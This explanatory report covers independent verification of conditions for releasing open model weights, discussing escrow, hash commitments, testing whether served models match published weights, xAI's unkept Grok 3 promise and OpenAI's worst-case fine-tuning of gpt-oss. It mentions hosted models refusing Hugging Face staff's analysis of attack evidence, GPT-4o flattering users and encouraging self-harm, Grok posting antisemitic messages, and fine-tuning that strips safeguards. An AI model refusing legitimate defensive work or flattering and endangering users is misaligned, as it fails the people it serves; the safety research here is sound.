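# Independent verification that conditions for opening model weights have been met

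## What has to be checked before weights are opened, and who could check it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large model can have trillions, which together determine how it turns a question into an answer. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Some hold the weights back at first but promise to publish them after a stated event or finding, known as a release condition. Independent verification means that someone other than the developer determines whether the condition has been met before the weights are published.

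### Hosted access and published weights

Under hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers, and the weights stay with the developer. The developer can log what people ask, block accounts, add filters, and repair the model or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has open weights, and users were downloading it more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

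Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops casual users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), motivated people can still get a copy from someone who saved or reposted it. They can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues note that even a model built to withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning may fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

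Not everyone can run a model as soon as its weights are published. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its Kimi K3. But hardware gets cheaper, and copies of the weights remain available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats the irreversibility of release as a defining feature of the whole subject, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

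### Four release conditions

A delay condition is met once a fixed time has passed, such as six months, which is roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised for its model Grok 3. A successor condition is met once the developer has replaced the model, as when a company promises to open version 4 after version 5 takes over. A parity condition is met once open models are as capable as the withheld one, for instance when a downloadable model matches it on an agreed set of tests. A clean-record condition is met after a period of use without serious incidents, such as a year of hosted service.

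Anyone can check whether a date has passed, and a product launch is nearly as easy to check. Under either condition, though, the developer may publish a weaker or altered model instead of the one customers used. A hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the file that the developer publishes early, would show that the file has not changed since, but not that the servers were running it. With a successor condition, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer retired version 4 when it launched version 5, because only the developer's own records show which model still answers customers.

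Checking parity requires comparing the withheld model with models that are already open. Anyone can test the open models, but outsiders can reach the withheld one only through a hosted service, whose filters hide part of what it can do, or not at all if the company has never offered it. Of the four conditions, a clean record depends most on private evidence. The public learns of incidents that reach the press or the courts, but the developer holds the usage logs, abuse reports and records of suspended accounts.

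Actual promises are often looser than any of these. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, July 2026) reported that the start-up Thinking Machines would release the weights of Inkling-Small "after testing", and the company had released them by the end of the month. Tse and colleagues, whose framework the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, report that Z.AI published the full weights of GLM-5.3 only after its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Both decisions may have been sensible, but when the condition is the developer's own testing, outsiders can't tell whether it has been met or what result would have stopped the release.

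### Choosing, measuring and certifying

Suppose a developer promises to open a model "when open models have caught up". Somebody has to choose the condition by deciding which tests to use, which open models to compare, and how close is close enough. Somebody then has to measure both sides by running the tests. Finally, a certifier has to compare the results with the rule and state whether the condition has been met.

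When a company publishes its scores and its weights on the same morning, readers cannot tell whether it set its conditions for release before or after it saw the scores. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division of labour that would prevent this. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need checking, and the verifying body would not decide which risks deserve attention. Before testing starts, the verifying body would record the question, the exact version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs, and it would have to justify any later change. Its finding would cover only that version, which matters a good deal for open weights because a developer could keep training the model between the test and the publication.

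How to choose the right checks is still an unsolved problem. Thinking Machines would widen access to its models in stages, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next as an open question.

A certifier can therefore be entirely right and the release can still be dangerous. A model does not change when a date passes or a successor arrives. Parity is more informative, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already download adds little risk. Thinking Machines relied mainly on that comparison when it opened its Inkling models, but it called such a finding important but not sufficient, and also asked whether Inkling's ease of customisation might make harmful abilities easier to use. Small increases also compound. If each release may be 5 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous open model before it, ten releases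 in a row can raise the level by 63 per cent, even though each one passes. On clean records, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

A more direct approach is the worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer retrains its own model for harmful tasks to see what someone misusing the weights could make it do. Tse and colleagues consider it a necessary step before any open release of a frontier model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it among the priorities for open-weight models. It too is limited, because current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a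 Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

### Who could certify

The most likely certifier is the developer itself, and Meta's release of Muse Spark in October 2026 is an example of this self-certification. The developer's board could also certify, as could a third-party evaluator, which is an outside organisation that the developer pays to test the model or review its tests. Some government institutes have the necessary skills, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A neutral agent could hold a copy of the weights under contract and publish it when the contract's terms are met. The public can check whether a set number of days has passed and test whatever it can access. Four tests help to judge how far to trust any of these parties when it says the conditions have been met.

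An evaluator first needs access to more than what the developer selects. Without it, the evaluator is, in a phrase Kalkar and colleagues borrow from an earlier survey, "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessments as voluntary, concentrated among a few developers, and typically subject to confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying.

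Kalkar and colleagues report that few evaluators are competent to do this work, and that many of them share professional circles and assumptions with the people they evaluate. Those ties also weaken their independence, but the most obvious threat to independence is money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Developers today likewise choose and pay their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies instead pay into a common fund whose administrator assigns the evaluator. Evaluators can also be influenced in ways other than payment, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) covers who controls the computing power and the access to the model, and whether evaluators may publish their results and continue the work.

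The fourth test is whether the evaluator can stop a release. If it can't, the developer can release the weights the same week the evaluator writes a damning report. Recent American law does little to give evaluators this power. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators earn a state designation but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but this falls well short of letting auditors block a release.

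| Certifier | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | Yes |
| Developer's board | What managers supply or directors demand | Varies | Partial | Yes |
| Paid evaluator | What the contract grants | High within its speciality | Weak while the developer chooses and pays | Only if the contract grants it |
| Government institute | By agreement or by law | High on security risks | Good towards the developer, less so towards politicians | Only if a law grants it |
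| Neutral agent | The deposited weights | Enough for a date, little for capabilities | Good if the developer cannot dismiss it | Over its own copy only |
| Public | Published facts | Wide but scattered | High | None |

No row is strong in every column, and how much this matters depends on the condition. If the condition is a date, a neutral agent needs little more than a calendar and the right weights file. It can publish the weights even if the developer has become reluctant, but it cannot prevent early publication, because the developer still has its own copy. If the condition is a clean record, the agent is close to useless without the logs.

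### The two errors

If a certifier wrongly approves a model, weights that should have stayed closed are released, and nobody can undo the release. Wrongly refusing approval delays researchers who need the weights themselves, as well as users who want to run the model on private data or adapt it to a neglected language.

Waiting for weights to be opened can sometimes cause more than inconvenience. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. According to Commey, when Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

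Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same capability. In his illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43, so after a year 61 per cent of the attackers but only 50 per cent of the defenders would have one. Casual attackers have almost no other route, so nearly all of their access would come from a release. Commey ran his model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them and continued control in 18.3 per cent, but these shares shifted considerably when he widened or narrowed the ranges of his assumptions. There is therefore no general figure for the harm either error would cause, and a certifier has to estimate both for each model.

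To illustrate what follows from such an estimate, suppose a wrong "yes" does 100 units of harm on average and a wrong "no" does 5, the value of half a year's lost use. A certifier who is 90 per cent sure that the condition holds should refuse, because the expected harm is 10 units from saying yes (a tenth of 100) and 4.5 from saying no (nine tenths of 5). At 96 per cent the figures are 4 and 4.8, so the certifier should say yes. The break-even level of confidence is the harm of a wrong "yes" divided by the sum of the two harms, which here is 100/105, or about 95.2 per cent.

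That threshold depends on when the certifier will look again. If the next review is a month away, a wrong "no" does perhaps 1 unit of harm, and the required confidence rises to 99 per cent. If a refusal were final and a wrong one did 25 units of harm, 80 per cent would be enough. Frequent reviews therefore reduce the harm from a wrong refusal, provided that each brings new evidence. Otherwise, users bear the same unit of harm every month while the certifier learns nothing new.

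Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company cannot benefit from hiding information. A promise to publish weights can create the opposite incentive. A developer that no longer wants to publish could withhold data from the certifier and cite the missing evidence for years. A certifier that refuses approval on these grounds ought to name what was missing and who withheld it.

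The same arithmetic shows how much less reliable approvals become when an evaluator is lenient. Suppose developers say their condition holds in 1,000 cases, and it does in 800. A careful evaluator approves 95 per cent of the sound cases and mistakenly approves 20 per cent of the others, giving 760 right approvals and 40 wrong ones. Its approvals are correct 95 per cent of the time, slightly below the 95.2 per cent in the example. If the evaluator wants repeat business and approves 60 per cent of the unsound cases, only 86 per cent of its approvals are correct. A second careful evaluator, gathering its own evidence on the 800 cases the first careful evaluator approved, would raise the figure from 95 to almost 99 per cent. A second evaluator that read the same logs from the same developer would add much less, since whatever misled the first would probably mislead the second.

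## xAI's Grok promises, and escrow as a way to enforce a date

A date is easy to check, but xAI still missed the one it set for publishing Grok 3's weights. It had not published them as of early December 2026.

### What Musk promised and what xAI published

On 11 March 2024 Musk wrote that xAI would open Grok within a week. Six days later xAI released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use for almost any purpose. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the files as the raw base model from a training phase that ended in October 2023, before any tuning for dialogue, so they were not the chatbot that xAI's subscribers were using.

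According to The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*, Musk said at the Grok 3 launch in February 2025 that xAI would open each version when the next was "fully out". Grok 2 would follow once Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August, about six months after it launched Grok 3 and six weeks after it launched Grok 4. In a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and xAI's best of the previous year, and wrote that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months".

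That implied a release in late February 2026. Early that month someone asked Musk on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly wrote that the reply fulfilled the August pledge, although xAI had published nothing. In July, Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarised complaints on Reddit that the model had still not appeared. An anonymous digest of a forum thread is weak evidence, but systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, a reference page current to 10 July, also lists Grok 3 as proprietary. At the start of December, more than nine months after the promised date, Grok 1 and Grok 2 were still the only Grok language models with open weights.

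| Model | Launch | Next version | Weights opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | Grok 1.5, March 2024 | March 2024, shortly before xAI announced Grok 1.5 |
| Grok 1.5 | March 2024 | Grok 2, August 2024 | No |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Not by early December 2026 |

Only Grok 2 supports TechBriefly's claim that xAI opens an old model after the newer one has stabilised. TechBriefly gives Grok 1 as its example, but xAI opened Grok 1 before announcing a successor, and it never opened Grok 1.5.

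xAI's terms for opening a model also became stricter between Grok 1 and Grok 2. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Grok 2's licence forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models, requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines, and requires anyone who passes the model on to display "Powered by xAI". None of those limits applied to Grok 1. A company can therefore keep a promise to open a model and still decide at release how much people may do with it.

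### Why a condition anyone could observe did not bind

Musk's rule included no measure of stability and did not assign anyone outside xAI to apply one. "Mature and stable" might mean few crashes, few complaints, or that the engineers had moved on to other work. If Grok 3 met that description only in August 2025, when xAI released Grok 2's weights, it did so after xAI had already replaced it as its flagship.

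A developer could write a much tighter successor condition. It could promise to publish the old weights 90 days after the new model becomes the default for paying customers, or on the day the old model leaves its API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. xAI's customer notice *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* documents that day for Grok 3, stating that requests would go to Grok 4.3 from noon Pacific time. A developer that doesn't want to publish could still delay the retirement trigger by keeping the old model running for a few customers. To limit that delay, the promise could require publication on retirement or 18 months after launch, whichever comes first.

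Grok 3's weights would have stayed unreleased even if the promise had been better drafted. By the middle of May 2026 the six months were over, several newer versions were out, and xAI had withdrawn the model from its API, so the condition had been met on any reading of what Musk had said. Everyone could see this, but nobody outside xAI could force a release, because only xAI had the files and Musk's readers had no contract with him. American courts generally enforce a promise only for someone who gave something in return or was harmed by reasonably relying on it, and a post that gives the date as "about 6 months" is a weak basis for reliance.

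xAI also had an incentive to delay, because a company gains goodwill when it announces a release, while the disadvantages come later, when it publishes the weights. Alomar, in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, wrote in August 2025 that the commitment positioned xAI as a challenger to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Publishing the weights would reveal Grok 3's parameter count and architecture, which xAI has never disclosed. If its current models share that design, competitors would learn something about them too. It is not known whether this is why xAI held back, but any developer that makes a similar promise will have the same incentive to delay when the date arrives.

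### How software escrow works

Companies that depend on a supplier's software have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A hospital that runs on a small firm's program will need the source code if the firm goes bankrupt, but the firm won't hand over its main asset in advance. In software escrow, the firm deposits the code with a neutral company, the escrow agent, under a contract that the hospital usually signs too.

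The supplier deposits its files with the escrow agent and replaces them whenever it ships a new version. In the most basic verification, the agent confirms that the files open and match an inventory. In a thorough one, its engineers build the program from the deposited code alone and compare the result with what the customer runs, which can reveal missing components. The contract lists the release conditions, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the software.

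If the hospital thinks one of these has occurred, it sends the agent a written notice. The agent forwards the notice to the supplier, which has a fixed period, often ten business days, to object. If the supplier does not respond, the agent hands over the code. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides. The agent therefore rarely has to judge anything difficult, and in a dispute the arbitrator acts as the certifier.

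Model weights need a somewhat different contract. The deposit has to include everything required to run the model. The download page for xAI's Grok 2 lists 42 files totalling about 500 gigabytes, and users also need the right software, the right format for their questions, and eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. To check the deposit, an escrow agent would have to rent such a machine, load the model and question it. The developer should also sign the public licence on the day of the deposit. Otherwise the agent might publish files that nobody can legally use, or the developer might tighten the terms later, as xAI did between Grok 1 and Grok 2.

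The contract also has to narrow the developer's right to object. Arbitration can last longer than a six-month delay, so a developer that could object on any ground could hold up the release long past the agreed date. For a delay condition, the contract could limit objections to whether the date has arrived.

The public can't sign an escrow contract with the developer, but a university or a non-profit organisation could, and it could then go to court if the developer never made the deposit or the agent failed to publish. A precedent in free software is the 1998 agreement between KDE, a volunteer project that makes a desktop for Linux, and Trolltech, which owned Qt, the toolkit used to build that desktop. If Qt's owner stops releasing the free edition for 12 months, a foundation in which KDE has the deciding vote may publish Qt under a very permissive licence.

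That agreement survived Qt's sale to Nokia in 2008 and to Digia in 2012. In 2020 KDE's representatives reported that Qt's owner, which was under pressure to raise revenue, was considering reserving new versions for paying customers for the first 12 months. That was the longest delay allowed by the contract, which another party could enforce. xAI was also sold, to SpaceX, in February 2026, the month Musk's six-month deadline expired. If xAI had deposited the weights in escrow the previous August, with an instruction to publish them on 23 February, neither the sale nor a change of mind would have affected the release.

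### Licences that open on a date

Some software companies bind themselves to a date without an escrow agent. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB wrote, lets a company publish its code at once while restricting commercial use. Each version switches to a named open-source licence on a set change date or four years after the company first published that version, whichever comes first. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud servers, adopted the licence in August 2023. The Functional Source License, which the software company Sentry introduced the same year, shortens the wait to two years.

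These licences work because the company has already handed over the files and granted the future permission in a document that accompanies every copy. On the change date, the permission takes effect without any action by the company, which can't refuse even if it regrets the decision, so a user who kept a copy doesn't need a certifier.

A licence with a change date does nothing for a withheld model, because a licence gives permission to use a file but does not supply it. If xAI had announced in 2025 that Apache 2.0 would apply to Grok 3 from February 2026, the public would now be allowed to use the weights but unable to download them. A change date would suit a model such as Grok 2, which people can already download under restrictive terms. Escrow and a dated licence therefore complement each other, since the agent supplies the files on one date and any remaining limits on their use expire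 on another.

### Showing that the file has not changed

An agent that publishes on time might still publish the wrong model. The developer could deposit a weaker model or persuade the agent to accept a late substitute. A hash commitment rules out the late substitute, and the public can check it without trusting the agent.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer can publish it on the model's launch day.

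At launch, the developer of a model the size of Grok 2, which has 42 files totaling 500 gigabytes, would compute a fingerprint of each file, list the results, and then compute a fingerprint of the list. At one gigabyte a second, this would take a little over eight minutes. The developer would publish the final 64-character fingerprint in the launch announcement, and other people would save copies so that nobody could change it unnoticed. When the developer deposited the files, the escrow agent would repeat the computation to confirm that they matched the announced fingerprint.

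Six months later the agent publishes the files and the list. Anyone who downloads them can run the same calculation and compare the result with the string from launch day. If the strings match, the files are the ones the developer committed to. If they don't, the list shows which of the 42 files changed. The developer can also publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions, so that the check still works if someone finds a weakness in one.

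For the scheme to work, the developer has to settle on the release format at launch, because saving the same weights in another format, or rounding the numbers to save space, changes the fingerprint even when the model behaves almost identically. The developer also has to publish one clearly labelled fingerprint for each version. Otherwise, it could publish ten unlabelled fingerprints and later release whichever model suits it.

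It can be hard to tell which version of Grok a set of weights contains. xAI labels the weights that Musk called Grok 2.5 "Grok 2", and describes them as a model it trained and used in 2024. But xAI offered more than one Grok 2 that year, including an updated one for API customers in December. Grok 3 changed as well. In July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, and xAI reversed some of the changes within days because the chatbot was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. Someone who wants "Grok 3" for research would want to know whether the file dates from before or after that episode, and a dated fingerprint would settle this.

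A matching hash doesn't show that the deposited model is the one the company ran on its servers. A company could train a weaker model, commit to it on launch day, deposit it, and run a better one throughout, and every hash would still match. The models could also differ without a planned fraud, as when Meta entered one version of Llama 4 in a public ranking and released another.

### Comparing a served model with published weights

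To close that gap, a tester has to compare how the hosted and published models behave. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question, and the tester has to compare the spread of answers. Suppose the tester asks each model for a random number from 1 to 10, and the hosted model answers 7 in 40 per cent of cases and the published one in 30 per cent. With 100 answers from each, chance alone would often produce a difference that large, since it is only about 1.5 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). With 1,000 answers from each, the difference is about 4.7 times the standard error, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

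A thorough test uses many prompts and whole passages of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes such a method. It collects answers from the hosted service and from the reference weights, then scores how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the groups as within them. To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

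With an average of only ten answers per prompt, their test caught a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. They then tried it on commercial services that claimed to run four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

A company will fail the test if it rounds the weights to save memory or adds a watermark or its own hidden instructions, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. A pass means only that any difference was too small to detect from that many answers to those prompts. Two models could agree on ten thousand ordinary questions and still differ on the few that matter to someone planning an attack.

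Llama was also an easy case in one respect, because its weights and hosted services were available at the same time. Under a delay or successor condition, the public usually gets the weights after the hosted model has been withdrawn. For example, xAI says it now uses Grok 4.3 to answer requests for "grok-3". If xAI published the genuine Grok 3 weights, a tester who compared them with that service would find a mismatch and might accuse the company of fraud.

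Somebody therefore has to collect the model's answers while it is still in service. Outsiders could save several thousand, with the prompts, dates and settings, and publish a fingerprint of the archive to show that they didn't invent it later. A set of public tests that anyone can replay would serve much the same purpose. An escrow agent could do better than either because it has the weights from the first day. It could open ordinary customer accounts, send questions that look like normal traffic to the developer, and compare the answers with those from its own copy. If it did this at unannounced times until the model retired, the developer would have to run the deposited model for everyone or risk getting caught.

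Hardware may offer more direct proof. Some recent processors can sign a statement of exactly which software they have loaded, and a developer could have them include the fingerprint of the weights. Customers could then compare the signed fingerprint of the model that answered them with the launch-day string. They would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspects the software, and the evidence would cover only the machines that the developer chooses to set up this way.

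### Theft, and dangers found after the deposit

An escrow copy gives thieves another target. An escrow company used to storing accounting software may spend less on protecting the weights than a frontier developer would. A thief who copied the deposit, and anyone he sold it to, would have the weights before the release date.

Encryption reduces this risk if no single organisation holds the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the owner splits the key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it, but two learn nothing about it. If two shares are meant to be enough, the owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the number that serves as the key, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but a line through one holder's point could cross the axis anywhere.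 To require three shares, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into any one holder, and the break-ins are independent, he has about a 0.12 per cent chance of getting three or more of the five shares. He would still need to steal the encrypted file. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable on release day, the chance that at least three are available is 99.1 per cent. Both figures get worse if the holders share a weakness, such as using the same cloud provider or answering to the same government. The agent also has to test the model and compute its fingerprint before the developer encrypts the file, because the agent can't tell whether an encrypted file contains the model or 500 gigabytes of noise.

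Automatic release has a different problem, which is that it ignores anything people learn after the deposit. In six months, users may find that a model helps with a kind of attack nobody tested, or someone may build tools that make an old model far more capable. Timed encryption is the clearest example. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly publish a new random value every few seconds, lets anyone encrypt a file so that the value published at a chosen future time will unlock it. A developer could post its encrypted weights at launch without needing an escrow agent or key holders. Once copies had spread, though, nobody could prevent them from being unlocked, even if strong evidence of danger emerged.

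Key holders can wait, so a contract could give them or a separate panel a narrow power to suspend release. The developer should be able to submit evidence but not to order the suspension, because a company that regrets its promise has a strong incentive to report a danger just before the release date. The contract should also define what counts as evidence. A worst-case fine-tuning test might qualify if it shows that the model gives attackers substantially more help than models they can already download. A general worry about powerful AI would not qualify, because the developer already knew about it when it set the date.

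The panel would often use even a narrow power to suspend release if it weighed the harm of a wrongful release against the harm of needless delay. Suppose again that a wrongful release does 100 units of harm and each month of needless delay does 1. A needless two-month suspension does 2 units of harm, so the panel should suspend whenever it sees more than about a 2 per cent chance (2 divided by 102) that release would be a serious mistake. Few panels could rule out a risk of that size for a frontier model. If they learned nothing in the two months, the same calculation would justify suspending for another two.

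The contract therefore has to limit renewals of a suspension as well as the grounds for one. It might allow one suspension of 60 days, during which an outside evaluator tests the deposited weights, and one extension if the panel publishes its reasons. If the tests confirm the danger, the panel can cancel the release and the holders can destroy their shares of the key. If the tests don't confirm it, or nobody finishes them in time, the holders combine their shares and publish the weights.

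## OpenAI's gpt-oss: outside reviewers before an open release

An outside evaluator testing model weights for danger needs to know which tests to run and what result should stop the release. OpenAI had to settle both in the summer of 2025, as it prepared its gpt-oss models. It retrained the larger model for harmful tasks and asked outsiders to criticise the method, but decided itself whether to release the models.

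### A delay for safety tests

OpenAI first planned to release an open-weight model in June 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", a reason unrelated to safety. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that his team wanted more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", and that he gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, pointed out that the company could not withdraw the model after releasing it.

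OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so many more people could run it than a model like Kimi K3.

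Altman had not said which tests would end the delay or what result would prolong it. OpenAI did not disclose which tests it had run until the day it released the weights.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI researchers ran a worst-case fine-tuning test to find out how capable gpt-oss-120b could become (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove refusals. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.

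The money matters less to that assumption than it seems to. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker would mainly lack the data, the expertise and the budget for failed attempts.

The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions, also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left that area out because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change this. They made one copy of the model that no longer refused requests, then trained other copies further in each of the two areas. Removing the refusals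 was easy, and the model kept its general abilities.

For comparison they used o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three models that were already open: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's own four biology tests gave these results for the retrained gpt-oss-120b:

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
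| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do once it is retrained. On the questions that required long written answers, the released model scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained copy beat the experts.

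SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The models attempted "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. On the professional-level set, the retrained copy scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help.

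Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

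The study also raised doubts about one of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet its hosted model o4-mini, trained without the same halving, did no better on biology than gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues contrast this with other studies in which filtering sharply reduced hazardous biology knowledge, and suggest that how the data is filtered matters.

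### Below the threshold, and little beyond other open models

OpenAI used these scores to argue that gpt-oss stays below the framework's High level, even after hostile retraining, and that it adds little to what people could already download. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

Nobody directly measured how much gpt-oss would help a novice. The absolute claim, that the retrained gpt-oss was below High, rests on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The retrained model scored below o3 on most tests. In cybersecurity this left a wide margin, because OpenAI considered o3 well short of the threshold. The margin in biology was much thinner. OpenAI was already treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted that o3 had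 beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA.

A lot therefore depended on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions. A model whose true ability matched the experts' 54 per cent would still score below about 49 per cent roughly one time in six, depending on which questions came up. Whether a model passes also depends on which expert score OpenAI treats as the threshold. On the test of hands-on knowledge, every model beat the 63 per cent that marks a strong individual expert, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus.

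The relative claim has a different weakness, because OpenAI's point of comparison changed during testing. It was first DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out in July, and OpenAI concluded from its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained model. SecureBio's assessment covered neither. The delay gave OpenAI time for more tests, but it also made it easier to argue that gpt-oss was only on par with other open models.

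OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, and it gave gpt-oss web browsing that most of them lacked. Both differences favour gpt-oss, so the scores probably overstate its lead. That is a cautious error for a developer trying to show that a release adds little. TroubleshootingBench is an exception, because even the original gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the three open models.

For cybersecurity OpenAI offered no such comparison, since o3 was the only baseline. The case for release there rested on the absolute claim alone.

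Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small but described their results as noisy. They also warned that small increases can compound over a series of open releases. OpenAI left the final finding on the model's risk level to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area.

### What the reviewers saw and recommended

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. They received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and results from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already retrained in a similar way. According to METR, the material also included transcripts of o4-mini's tests. The reviewers could question the researchers in a one-hour session. OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss in light of their advice. SecureBio also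 tested the retrained gpt-oss.

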